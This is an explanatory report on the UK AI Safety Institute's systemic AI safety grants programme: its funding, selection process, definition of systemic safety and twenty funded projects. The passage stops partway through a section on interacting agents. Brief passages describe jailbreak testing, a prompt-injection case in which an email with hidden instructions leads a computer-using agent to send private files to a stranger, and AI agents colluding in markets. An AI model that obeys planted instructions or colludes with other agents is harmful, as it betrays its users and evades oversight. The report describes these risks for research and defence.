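# The UK AI Safety Institute's systemic AI safety grants

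## What was the grants programme, and how were its projects chosen?

The Systemic AI Safety Grants programme is a British government fund for research into the risks that deployed AI poses to society. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the fund in May 2024 with a budget of up to £8.5 million. AISI used "systemic" AI safety to mean safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment, as distinct from making AI models themselves safer. In April 2025 it named the first twenty projects, each with a grant of up to £200,000. Between the call for proposals and that announcement, the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute and kept its initials.

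### The institute before the grants

The government set up AISI in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The team started work in late June 2023, judging by the earliest post listed on AISI's website, a progress report of 7 September on its first eleven weeks. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and mainly tested frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. From the winter of 2023–24 it tested some of them before their release.

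For a test of this kind, the testers choose an area in which a model's ability could be dangerous, such as hacking, chemistry or biology. They write tasks whose results they can check, give them to the model and score the results. For some tasks, they also give the model software tools and let it work through many steps to see how far it gets without human help. Other tests try to get past the model's safeguards with "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to trick the model into giving an answer that its developer trained it to refuse.

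AISI published its first results, covering five language models, on 20 May 2024, two days before it announced the grants. Computer Weekly reported that all five were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some produced harmful answers even when nobody had tried to trick them. Several showed PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. The models could solve basic to intermediate cyber security challenges, but none could carry out longer, more complex tasks without human oversight.

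Results like these are little evidence of whether a hospital, a bank or a newsroom could cope with what a model does, or with people who misuse it. *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the guidance page AISI published on the day of the announcement, conceded that the institute had so far focused on how models could be misused or cause accidental harm, and that the risks also depended on the systems and infrastructure around them. The grants were a way to buy expertise that AISI, an organisation of model testers, did not have in-house.

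### From announcement to awards

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced the programme on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to the UK government's press notice, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, two people would lead the programme: Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher who joined AISI on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI. The notice lists UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as delivery partners.

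Nearly five months passed before researchers could apply, and the government changed during that time. The new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the programme but justified it differently. Donelan had presented it as the next step in making AI safe across all of society. The call opened on 15 October 2024 with the UK government's notice *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. In it, Kyle said that his focus was on speeding up the adoption of AI, and that the grants would help by building public trust.

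The partners had also changed. The October notice listed the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK but no longer the Turing, and gave no reason. A Turing team later won one of the twenty grants, which would have been awkward if the Turing had still been helping to run the competition, but its removal from the list and the later award may be unrelated.

Both of the October partners belong to UKRI, the UK's largest public funder of research and development. EPSRC funds university research in engineering and the physical sciences, including computing, and Innovate UK funds businesses to develop new products and services. Together they could handle applications from universities and start-ups, and they already had systems for finding reviewers, checking budgets and paying out grants. AISI had no such systems, and on its grants page it describes the programme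 as the first grant scheme it delivered.

AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the entry on the government's grants portal, set an application deadline of 26 November 2024, six weeks after the opening. Applicants would hear by mid-December whether they had been shortlisted. An expert panel would meet in early January, the final decision would follow by the middle of that month, and the grants would start on 5 February 2025.

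The public announcement came eight weeks after the planned start. The post listing the winners, AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, is undated, but AISI's index of posts dates it to 3 April 2025. It is unclear how much the projects themselves were delayed. Funders often tell winners privately long before they tell the press, so some teams may have begun in February. But the post describes what the projects will produce over the "next 12 months", which fits a spring start better because the grants ran for twelve months.

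### Money and eligibility

The government set aside £4 million of the £8.5 million for phase 1, the round of seed grants, enough for exactly twenty grants at the ceiling of £200,000. The remaining £4.5 million was for later phases, which would give larger awards to the ideas that looked most promising. According to the text of the call that the Cambridge data science centre C2D3 circulated in *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, winners would also be offered computing resources where a project needed them, and access to specialists in AI and in the sectors under study.

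AISI's list of winners does not give the amount each received. King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) reports "up to £400,000" for the university's two projects together, so at least those two seem to have had the maximum grant available to them. A grant of that size pays for a small team for a year, but not for a long study. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the official list of questions and answers for applicants, states that AISI would grant extensions only in exceptional circumstances under equality law, and that projects had to cover any overspend from other sources. Grant holders had to report progress every quarter and tell their project officer at once if spending differed by more than 5% from the year's plan.

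The same document required the project lead to work for an organisation in the UK. This could be one that UKRI already recognised as eligible for its funding, such as a university, or a non-academic body that could lawfully receive a government subsidy, such as a business or charity. Parts of government could also host a grant. A researcher without an employer needed a host organisation to apply.

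Researchers abroad could join as co-leads but could not become the lead, even if the British lead stepped down. Up to 30% of a grant, or at most £60,000, could go to international partners. The British organisation received all the money and passed on the partners' share. Two of the twenty winning teams list overseas institutions, in Canada and Australia.

AISI allowed each researcher to lead only one application and co-lead one more, but it set no limit on the number a university could submit. Grant holders kept the intellectual property in their work, on condition that they made every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and released any software under an open-source licence.

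These rules kept the field of applicants wide, as AISI intended. In May 2024 Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* quoted the institute as saying that it had designed the process to be "maximally inclusive" and that applying should be fast and easy. The programme's stated aims included reaching groups that AISI knew little about or had underestimated. AISI therefore asked for only a rough budget at the first stage and gave shortlisted applicants until 9 January 2025 to supply a detailed one. Proposals could deal with any sector, provided they concerned risks from frontier AI over the next two to five years and did not set out to improve the models themselves.

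### How AISI chose the twenty

More than 300 applications came in. They passed through three filters: outside reviewers, an expert panel and finally AISI itself.

The outside reviewers were volunteers. UKRI's open invitation, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), asked people from universities, industry and charities to put their names forward while the call was still running. The reviewers UKRI chose had from 28 November to 5 December 2024 to read and score applications online, and were told to expect about three hours of work. More than 150 people took part, none of whom worked for UKRI or AISI.

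Those figures allow a rough estimate of how long reviewers spent on each proposal at this stage. If 150 reviewers gave three hours each, they spent 450 hours on 300 applications, or an hour and a half per application. AISI has not said in its account of the selection how many reviewers scored each proposal, but three reviewers would have had about half an hour each, and nine would have had ten minutes.

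The number of reviewers matters because reviewers disagree a good deal. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports on an experiment with a different UKRI scheme, in which the unit measured the consistency of reviewers' scores from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Consistency was 0.4 with three reviewers per application and 0.7 with nine. Applicants in that scheme reviewed each other, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. Still, if AISI's proposals had only three readers or so, the shortlist probably depended a fair amount on chance.

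In their guidance for applicants, the organisers also said that they "may use partial randomisation" to draw up the shortlist. In the usual form of this method, reviewers accept the best applications, reject the weakest, and hold a lottery for the remaining places among those in the middle, which are all good enough to fund but too close in quality to rank with confidence. AISI reserved the method for shortlisting, so an application chosen by lottery would still have had to go before the expert panel to win a grant.

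Funders use partial randomisation mainly because a lottery cannot favour famous names or familiar topics, and because it spares people the work of ranking proposals that hardly differ. There is little evidence that it reduces bias. UKRI (2025) analysed its use in an environmental research scheme and found only a small effect on bias, often too small to be statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect, since reviewers sort the applications into bands before the lottery, which cannot undo any bias in the sorting. UKRI still considers the method cheap and says it might ease the burden on panels. The UK Metascience Unit, which ran its own trials and simulations, concluded that the evidence so far does not show that partial randomisation is highly effective.

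It is not known whether AISI actually held a lottery. In its account of the selection, AISI says that the external reviewers shortlisted 82 applications but does not mention randomisation. The shortlist may have been based on scores alone, or there may have been a draw that AISI did not report. This makes some difference to applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist, because in a draw they may have lost by chance rather than because the reviewers preferred other proposals.

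The 82 proposals went to an expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, whom AISI also describes as an EPSRC member. The panel judged them on merit and potential impact, and AISI then chose the final twenty. AISI had said in advance that it would decide based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives", which left it free to pass over a highly rated proposal in favour of one that filled a gap. It describes the result as a portfolio that covers a diverse range of areas, which suggests that it gave some weight to balance between topics. AISI's post does not include the panel's ranking, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the institute followed it.

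AISI did not publish success rates, but they can be estimated from its figures. Taking "over 300" applications as 300, about 27% reached the panel (82 of 300), and 24% of those won a grant (20 of 82). Overall, just under 7% of applications succeeded. The true rate was somewhat lower, because there were more than 300 applications. If every applicant had asked for the full £200,000, the requests would have totalled about £60 million, seven times the budget of the whole programme and fifteen times that of phase 1.

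The overall success rate was so low because AISI had made applying easy, opened the call to every discipline and fixed the number of grants at around twenty before it knew how many people would be interested. The number of applications shows that many researchers were willing to describe their work as systemic AI safety when funding was available, but it is weaker evidence that a field of that name already existed.

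### What phase 1 was meant to achieve

AISI's guidance for applicants set two "primary success criteria" for the first phase. Phase 1 should identify promising directions for the larger grants of phase 2, and a shared understanding of systemic AI safety should form among the grant holders and beyond them. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the AISI post that launched the call, listed similar goals: a first understanding of the risks in key sectors, a wider research community, and a set of promising remedies to promote in later phases.

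A project could meet both criteria without making any hospital or power grid safer. That seems reasonable for one-year seed grants, since few interventions could be designed, tested and adopted in that time. But it means AISI set up phase 1 as a search, and its value depends on what somebody later does with the findings. In keeping with this, grant holders had to attend regular meetings, present work in progress to one another, take part in AISI's workshops and submit a report at the end of the grant.

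The second criterion is also harder to check, because AISI did not say how it would recognise a shared understanding, or who beyond the grant holders would need to share it. Whether it was met depends largely on how clear the idea was at the start, when applicants had little more than a short definition and a long list of examples.

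## What did the institute mean by systemic AI safety?

In its October 2024 questions and answers for applicants, AISI defined systemic AI safety as safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the present and future risks of AI deployment. It contrasted this with "model safety", which meant testing models and adding technical protections to them. AISI wanted both kinds of work. Powerful models were spreading quickly, and it thought society's systems had to be ready for them however well developers built them.

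### How the wording changed between May and October

Two parts of this definition stayed the same throughout the programme's 2024 documents: that the risk comes from AI in use, and that most of the remedy lies outside the model. The stated purpose of the remedy, however, changed.

In May 2024, the UK government presented systemic AI safety as an "emerging field" that would study how institutions, systems and infrastructure could adapt to the changes AI had brought about. On its guidance page of the same day, AISI said it wanted the research under way before developers built and released more advanced models.

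By October, the emphasis had shifted to protection and resilience. In its invitation to reviewers, UKRI said the field aimed for a world that was "more resilient to AI-related hazards" and able to enjoy AI's benefits. The new UK government also tied the research to economic growth, with Kyle arguing that public trust would speed up adoption.

These purposes can conflict. A school can adapt to pupils having chatbots by redesigning its exams, or try to protect its existing exams by buying detection software. A study that found neither worked might well lower public confidence in classroom AI, but it would still be useful. The government's argument holds only if research into risks leads to remedies or finds less danger than people feared.

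The change seems to have affected the presentation more than the rules. AISI told applicants that three kinds of research were in scope: studies of how frontier AI could expose weaknesses in societal systems, new data on how to deal with those weaknesses, and tests of interventions that might build resilience. It did not ask applicants to show that their work would raise public trust, and it still spoke of helping societal systems adapt.

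AISI did not always use the term carefully, however. In the launch post, it defined the field and then listed what look like the field's priority areas, starting with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the standard example of model safety. The post's next sentence suggests that the list was meant to describe AISI's existing work. When AISI restated the programme's objectives in 2025, one was to develop methods that "ensure AI systems operate safely and predictably at scale", which a researcher who worked only on models could have claimed to be doing. It was also unclear whether the field was new. AISI wrote on the grants portal of founding a field, but a group of machine learning researchers had been using nearly the same name since 2022 for a research area that only partly overlapped with AISI's.

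### Where AISI drew the line

The call came with a separate document of sample topics, the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, which uses AI-generated misinformation to show what was in and out of scope. One way to reduce misinformation is to fine-tune a model, or train a finished model further, so that it makes fewer false statements. AISI called this a model-focused approach and put it out of scope. Research into how people could come to trust legitimate digital content, even when AI output is often unreliable, was a systems-focused approach and in scope. In May the UK government had given a slightly different example, which was to act on the platforms that spread fake images rather than on the models that generate them.

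The two approaches fail in different circumstances. Fine-tuning a model helps people who use it and want true answers, but it does nothing about a propagandist who wants false ones and can pick another model. If news organisations attached digital signatures to their photographs, readers could check where a picture came from, whichever model had produced the fakes. But signatures wouldn't help somebody who asks a chatbot about a drug dose and gets a wrong answer.

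In the launch post, the AI Security Institute applied the same division to cyber attacks. Tests of a model measure how much it can help an attacker. Systemic work assesses how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and looks for ways to protect it, including by using frontier AI for defence. A water company would need to know both, because a plant with well-isolated controls may be in little danger even from a very capable model, while a mediocre model may be enough to break into a plant that never changed its default passwords.

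AISI therefore sorted projects by where they intervened, so the same risk could fall under either systemic safety or model safety. The distinction was not sharp. One sample topic was how an AI model's awareness of its own situation, or its ability to modify itself, would affect how it interacts with other models. AISI presumably counted this as systemic because it concerns interactions, but a model tester could reasonably call it model safety.

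### What AISI assumed about the near future

Applicants were to think two to five years ahead, which from October 2024 means until late 2029 at most. AISI said it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. For the period in question it offered five assumptions as examples:

- More of the economy would take up AI models.
- Models would become able to act on a user's behalf.
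- Models would get better at generating audio and video.
- Models might become more personalised to a user's tastes and beliefs.
- Models would more often interact with one another.

None of these was a bold prediction in 2024, and good evidence soon supported the first two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. It also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

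Research based on cautious assumptions stays useful even if AI progress slows down. But these assumptions meant that the call gave little encouragement to anyone who wanted to prepare society for systems far more capable than those of 2024, unless they could argue that such systems might arrive within five years.

### Five problems that cut across sectors

The sample topics begin with five problems that no sector could solve alone. The first is monitoring, since it is hard to protect a system from AI without knowing where people are using AI. The AI Security Institute also asked which societal systems advanced AI was most likely to affect, and how people who notice a risk could alert those who could act on it, for instance through incident reports. It asked what researchers could borrow from stress tests in finance and simulations in epidemiology and climate science. The last problem is market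 structure. If most hospitals bought their AI from the same two suppliers, for example, a fault at one supplier would affect a large part of the health service at once.

The second problem was how to use markets, and insurance in particular, to reduce risk. An insurer that charges more for riskier uses of AI gives its customers a financial reason to choose safer ones. But to set the price, it has to know how often things go wrong and how much the damage costs. AISI named two difficult cases, continuing harms that fall on particular communities and catastrophes that are rare but enormous. Insurers would have very few past claims to use in pricing the catastrophes.

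AISI also wanted infrastructure for AI agents, which it defined as models that perform complex tasks on digital platforms with limited supervision. It suggested identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, which might let a bank find out which agent had made a payment and on whose behalf. Some risks arise between an agent and its user or the outside world. Those that arise between two agents, or from a whole population of them, are harder to catch before release, because a laboratory can't easily reproduce a market in which thousands of agents from different companies trade with one another. AISI hoped applicants would take existing theories of how AI systems might collude and test them in particular sectors.

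The questions about governance tools were the least developed. AISI asked what technical systems national and international bodies would need to monitor and respond to risks across sectors, and whether technology that preserves users' privacy would allow real-time monitoring. It mentioned "circuit-breaking algorithms", a term that recalls stock exchange rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. It did not say what the AI equivalent would halt, and left applicants to work out what such an algorithm might look like.

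The last problem was systemic over-reliance, which in AISI's account occurs when many users or infrastructure companies act on incorrect AI output, or have no plan for a sudden loss of access to AI. Acting on incorrect AI output could be worse than ordinary human error, even at the same error rate. If 1,000 doctors face the same question and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about ten will err, and the other 990 can help to spot the mistake. If all 1,000 follow one AI model that is wrong on 1% of questions, the average is still ten errors per question, but the doctors all err on the same questions, so none of them is left to spot the mistake.

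AISI recognised that people could also rely on AI too little and miss out on its benefits. It suggested judging how much reliance is acceptable by how critical the task is and how easily something else could replace the model.

### The ten sectors

AISI then went through ten sectors and gave examples of risks and research for each.

| Sector | Examples of risks | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
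| Democracy and media | Manipulation of public opinion, loss of trust in institutions | Ways to measure and strengthen trust in democratic processes |
| Education | Poorer learning, disruption to assessment | Gathering evidence on AI in schools, new teaching methods |
| Economy and labour market | AI that replaces workers instead of making them more valuable | Retraining, incentives for AI that complements human work |
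| Health and biosecurity | Unclear responsibility for AI in healthcare, biological advances that favour attackers | Mapping who owns the risks, screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Finance and insurance | Collusion or insider trading without human intent, coordinated failures | Simulating failures, monitoring markets in real time |
| Law | Fake evidence, users who misunderstand their AI tools | Training lawyers and judges, tools for checking evidence |
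| Emergency services | Misallocated resources, failures during a crisis | Data governance, staff training, better incentives |
| Transport | Simultaneous failures across several transport systems | Assessing how much AI adds to this risk |
| Food, water and energy | More centralised control, and so larger failures | Monitoring and reducing the risk |
| Communications and IT | AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in infrastructure | Automated detection of threats and response to them |

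The list contains two different ideas of what makes a risk systemic. In finance, emergency services, transport, and food, water and energy, AISI worried mainly about many things failing together. Economists mean something close to this by systemic risk, as when one bank's collapse could bring down others. In education and the labour market, the concern is that AI gradually changes how an institution works, perhaps with no single moment of failure. A stress test could help with a coordinated failure in the financial system, but would be little use for finding out whether pupils are learning less than they used to.

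The evidence behind the entries also varied. AISI acknowledged limited evidence of AI's current impact on democracy, and many other entries describe possible events rather than ones that had already happened.

### A specimen problem

AISI outlined an example problem about legal and medical chatbots to show applicants how to set one out. The outline covered how researchers could classify and monitor people's reliance on AI models, and which tools would help people rely on legal and medical information from AI to the right degree.

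To show how widely AI had been adopted, AISI cited OpenAI's claim that more than 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used its GPT-4 model. AISI pointed to past incidents, including some with autonomous vehicles, as a sign that excessive reliance on AI could cause severe accidents and set off further failures. It conceded that AI also cuts costs, widens access and can improve services, so the aim could not simply be to reduce its use.

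At this point the outline narrows to law and medicine. AISI expected that over two to five years people would base increasingly critical decisions on chatbots' suggestions. Bad advice could do serious harm to an individual patient or client, but nobody knew what would happen at the scale of a whole health service or court system. According to AISI, public bodies and industry associations lacked three things they would need to find out:

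- figures on how widely people use AI for legal and medical information
- standard measures of appropriate reliance, and quality controls to ensure it
- scenarios for how AI could affect the basic functioning of the two sectors

AISI also explained why existing research did not fill these gaps. Benchmarks such as MedQA and LegalBench test what a model can answer, but not how it tends to behave in practice or how people use it. Some collections of real chatbot conversations include legal and medical advice, but there was no standard way to monitor use. Researchers had proposed indicators for the health of online information in connection with the EU's Digital Services Act, but AISI knew of none for law or medicine. Scenarios for advanced AI were still mostly verbal, while climate scientists had quantitative models. AISI ended the outline by claiming that most other critical infrastructure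 had the same gaps.

The opening is the weakest part. Its adoption figure came from the company selling the product, and a firm that uses GPT-4 to draft emails does not rely on it in the relevant sense. The list of gaps is much better because a research team could turn each one into a project.

The second gap would be especially hard to fill, because how much people use a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Researchers would have to count both how often doctors accept wrong advice from a chatbot and how often they reject good advice, since a doctor who always followed the chatbot would never reject good advice but would accept all of the wrong advice.

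### The research AISI drew on

AISI named two existing lines of research that took this approach and gave one work as an example of each.

Sociotechnical research treats people and technology as parts of one system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), the work AISI cited, was written by researchers at Google DeepMind. It divides the evaluation of AI into three layers and, like AISI, uses misinformation as its example. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who is using the system and whether it labels its content clearly. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in shared media. These effects depend on social norms and on whether fact-checking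 institutions exist.

AISI's programme corresponds most closely to the systemic layer, and the paper offers some evidence that researchers had neglected it. Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. The survey covered only methods already applied to generative AI, which was then new to most of the public, so systemic evaluations may have been scarce partly because society-wide effects had had little time to appear.

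Such evaluations are also rare for practical reasons. Societies are complicated, and many other things change while AI spreads. An effect may be too small to detect in any one conversation but still matter across millions of them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest pilot studies, staged releases, impact assessments after deployment, and forecasts or simulations before it.

AISI's other source was safety engineering, which grew out of work on aircraft, energy and other fields where accidents kill people. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. The first is that reliable components do not make a system safe, because safety depends on how all the parts, including people, rules and organisations, work together.

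In this approach, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. Engineers first identify the states that the system must never enter. They turn each of these into a constraint on design or operation, decide who must enforce it, and set up feedback, such as audits and incident reports, to show whether it is being met. Where possible, they redesign the system to remove the hazard altogether. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes such redesign as the gold standard in Leveson's method, but notes that any model of a system is only partial.

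Dobbe's account of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what the method adds. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of a system that classified people by risk. Dobbe argues that whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, ways to observe and act on the process, and a model of how it works. In his view, the Dutch system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not consider what a false accusation would do to a family.

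If the system's designers had treated false accusation as a hazard, they could have required proper legal protection for families who disputed the result. A more accurate algorithm would have led to fewer false accusations, but the innocent people still accused would have had no more legal protection.

This method is harder to apply to a whole society. Dobbe advises designers to draw a system's boundary to include conditions they have some control over. Hospital managers can do that, but nobody has comparable control over whether a country trusts its news. AISI seems to have seen the difficulty, since it suggested that healthcare projects might begin by identifying the decision makers and "risk owners".

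Both traditions include the model. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to combine results from all three layers, and Dobbe objects to safety work that stops at the model. AISI excluded model-focused projects because it was already doing that work itself. This division of labour makes sense, but a project that faithfully followed either tradition might well have ended by recommending a change to the model.

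### Other meanings of "systemic" in AI policy

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "systemic" in a different sense from AISI. In the Act, a "systemic risk" is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with significant effects on the European market or society that can spread through products built on those models. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to count if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. AISI would have classed most of these duties as model safety, so a project to help developers meet them would probably have been out of scope for a systemic safety grant.

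In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for one of three categories of risk from general-purpose AI, alongside malicious use and malfunctions. In the 2026 edition, systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Cyber attacks, manipulation and biological weapons fall under malicious use, and unreliable systems under malfunctions. AISI's sample topics include risks of all three kinds. Its use of "systemic safety" is closer to the Report's chapter on societal resilience, which comes under risk management. AISI staff help to run the Report's secretariat, so the institute has contributed to both uses of the word.

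An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be malicious use under the Report's definitions. Under EU law, it could be a systemic risk if the attackers relied on the abilities of the most advanced models. How the attack was classified made no difference for AISI's grants. An applicant only had to propose a way to protect the grid without altering the model.

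## Which twenty projects were funded, and did they fit the definition?

None of the twenty winning projects mentions a power grid in its title, and several aim to change how AI systems themselves behave. AISI's April 2025 announcement, *Strengthening AI resilience*, lists each project's title, leaders and organisations but has no abstracts. The teams behind the operating-system agents project, the Parity Model and C3Infer have explained their aims more fully elsewhere. For the other seventeen projects, the aims in the table are inferred from the titles and AISI's short description of its themes.

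| Lead organisation (partners) | Project | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Reduce the risk that false content leads to public disorder |
| Coventry University | Synthetic data in autonomous vehicle development | Assess the risks of developing self-driving vehicles with AI-generated data |
| Health and Safety Executive (Emlyn Square) | SAFEHAZ | Make AI safe to use in high-hazard workplaces |
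| Imperial College London | C3Infer | Keep data confidential while an AI model processes it |
| King's College London (Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics) | Evolving Human-AI Competencies | Develop the skills of people who work with AI-controlled machines |
| King's College London | Cooperative behaviour of generative agents | Evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate |
| Newton's Tree | CLIO | Introduce and oversee language models in clinical care |
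| Queen Mary University of London | Work for AI Safety (WAIS) | Train union members to recognise and counter AI risks at work |
| Ulster University | Agentic AI in judicial decision-making | Examine the use of AI agents in judges' decisions |
| University of Cambridge (Anglia Ruskin) | Guiding the boots on the ground | Help public bodies adopt AI safely and ethically |
| University of East Anglia (Sussex Business School) | BRA(AI)N | Build resilience and accountability in the use of AI |
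| University of Edinburgh | AEGIS | Guide investment strategies with AI |
| University of Edinburgh | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Understand and improve how agents treat one another |
| University of Glasgow (Edinburgh) | WearAI | Examine the harms of AI in smart wearables, especially to privacy |
| University of Leeds | AI agents in telecom | Study how agents make decisions and cooperate in telecom networks |
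| University of Nottingham | Learning infrastructure for systemic AI safety | Develop ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them |
| University of Oxford | Safety of operating-system agents | Evaluate and certify AI agents that use computers |
| University of Oxford | AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model | Build AI that recognises hard choices and involves people in them |
| University of Oxford (McGill, Mila) | Trustworthy AI agents for information veracity | Help people judge whether content is reliable |
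| University of Southampton (UCL, Queensland University of Technology) | PRIV-LOC | Prevent AI from working out people's locations from images |

Two of these are hard to interpret. AEGIS stands for "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", which sounds like a product for investors and an odd project for a safety fund to support. However, AISI describes its finance work as mapping and mitigating risks, so the team may have been more interested in how such a guide could go wrong. BRA(AI)N stands for "Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation", which could apply to almost any sector.

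### AISI's seven themes

AISI grouped the portfolio into seven themes without saying which project belonged to which. Matching its descriptions to the titles gives roughly these numbers:

- Making AI decisions safer: one project, the Parity Model.
- Protecting workers in AI-driven industries: three, on operators' skills, training for union members and AI in local government.
- Combating misinformation and disinformation: two.
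- Making AI safe and effective in high-stakes domains: six, on healthcare, finance, law, transport, high-hazard industries and the study of incidents. AISI also lists education here.
- Securing AI infrastructure: three, on confidential computing, operating-system agents and telecom networks.
- Protecting individual privacy: two, on wearables and on locating people from images.
- Understanding how AI agents interact: two.

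Nineteen of the twenty projects can be matched to a theme. That leaves BRA(AI)N and the theme of education unmatched, so BRA(AI)N may well be the education project. Its leader, Farhana Ferdousi Liza, lists education among her interests on her University of East Anglia profile. But she also lists healthcare, the public sector and social media, and one of her papers from the grant period is about misinformation, so this is only a guess.

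The themes mix sectors, kinds of harm and types of technology. For example, an AI agent in a telecom network could fit under infrastructure or interacting agents, and AISI put it under infrastructure. The themes are a fair guide to the topics, but they do not separate projects that work on society from those that work on AI.

### What the projects tried to change

Grouping the projects by what would change if they succeeded comes closer to AISI's own scope rule, which depended on where a project intervened. The count below includes each project once, grouped by the team's own account of its aim, by AISI's description if there is no such account, or by the project's title if there is neither.

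| What the project tries to change | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| A workplace, profession or public service | 9 | AEGIS, BRA(AI)N, CLIO, Evolving Human-AI Competencies, Guiding the boots on the ground, judicial decision-making, learning infrastructure, SAFEHAZ, WAIS |
| The behaviour of AI systems | 7 | Agents in games, cooperative behaviour of agents, operating-system agents, Parity Model, PRIV-LOC, synthetic data for vehicles, WearAI |
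| The information people receive | 2 | Disinformation during security incidents, information veracity |
| The infrastructure or network on which AI runs | 2 | C3Infer, agents in telecom |

The two privacy projects don't fit this scheme well because they concern information that AI gathers about people. PRIV-LOC could lead to a model that refuses to identify where a photograph was taken, or to people being more careful about the photographs they post. AISI called the solutions "sociotechnical", which suggests both.

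Other placements are also debatable. The Coventry project might change how car makers work as much as how their cars drive. The Leeds project could count as research on agents, and AEGIS and BRA(AI)N are in the first group mainly because AISI seems to have filed them under high-stakes domains. Depending on where these doubtful cases are placed, between four and ten projects concern the behaviour of AI systems. Even four is a fifth of the portfolio, in a programme that had excluded work on the models themselves.

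### A philosophical theory of hard choices

The Parity Model is the hardest award to reconcile with the call. AISI describes it as an improvement to AI decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between options. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, who leads the project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, objects to what she calls the "trichotomy assumption". According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, this is the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, that the two are "on a par".

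Suppose a hiring committee can't rank two candidates, one a better engineer and the other a better manager. If they were exactly equal, one more minor qualification would make the engineer the better choice. But the committee might be just as torn after learning she had one, which suggests that the two were never equal. A sceptic could reply that one candidate was better all along and the committee didn't know which.

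A conventional system would score both candidates and recommend the higher scorer. Chang's team wants a system that recognises a hard choice and passes it to the committee. The committee then clarifies which values matter most in this case, and its answer shapes both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also building a prototype app that uses a large language model to help people with personal decisions. The app would identify a hard choice, take the user through the values at stake and ask for a commitment that could resolve the choice. The project was to last a year and use simplified "toy" models.

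This could reasonably count as systemic work, because it changes how a machine and an institution share a decision. The AI Security Institute's sample topics included "context-specific failsafe mechanisms" to guard against excessive reliance on AI, and a hiring tool that stops and asks the committee could be one.

Chang, however, describes the project as an attempt to change AI "at the design level", because she thinks regulation alone is not enough. That is close to the definition of a model-focused approach. The recruitment work also fits poorly with the requirement to address frontier AI, because Chang suggests that traditional, rule-based systems might suit it well. The app fits better on both points, because it uses the kind of model the call was about and is meant to help people think through their own decisions.

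### Agents that use computers

An operating-system agent is an AI system that uses a computer on somebody's behalf, opening programs, reading the screen and clicking or typing. Adel Bibi, who leads the Oxford project on these agents, says they can, for example, send emails, make bank transactions and book travel. In the Oxford Department of Engineering Science's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, he says his team will create ways to evaluate agents, identify how attackers could interfere with them, and work towards certification and defences.

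An attacker could send the agent an email that contains hidden instructions. The agent, reading the email as part of its job, could mistake the instructions for its owner's and send private files to a stranger. The damage depends partly on things outside the model, such as which files the agent can open and whether a payment needs a second person's approval, so a model that is fairly safe on one computer could be dangerous on another.

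AISI had also invited work like Bibi's from the start. Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, a summary of the May 2024 notice, includes among its examples projects on the harmful secondary effects of AI systems that "take autonomous actions on digital platforms".

Still, AISI's definition of model safety included testing models, and evaluating an agent is not very different. Certification could count as either model safety or systemic safety. In machine learning, certifying a system usually means proving that no input within a given range can make it misbehave, which is a fact about the system. But a certificate could also be a document that a bank requires before it lets an agent into a customer's account, which would be a change to an institution and more clearly systemic. Bibi does not specify which kind he means.

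### Agents that meet other agents

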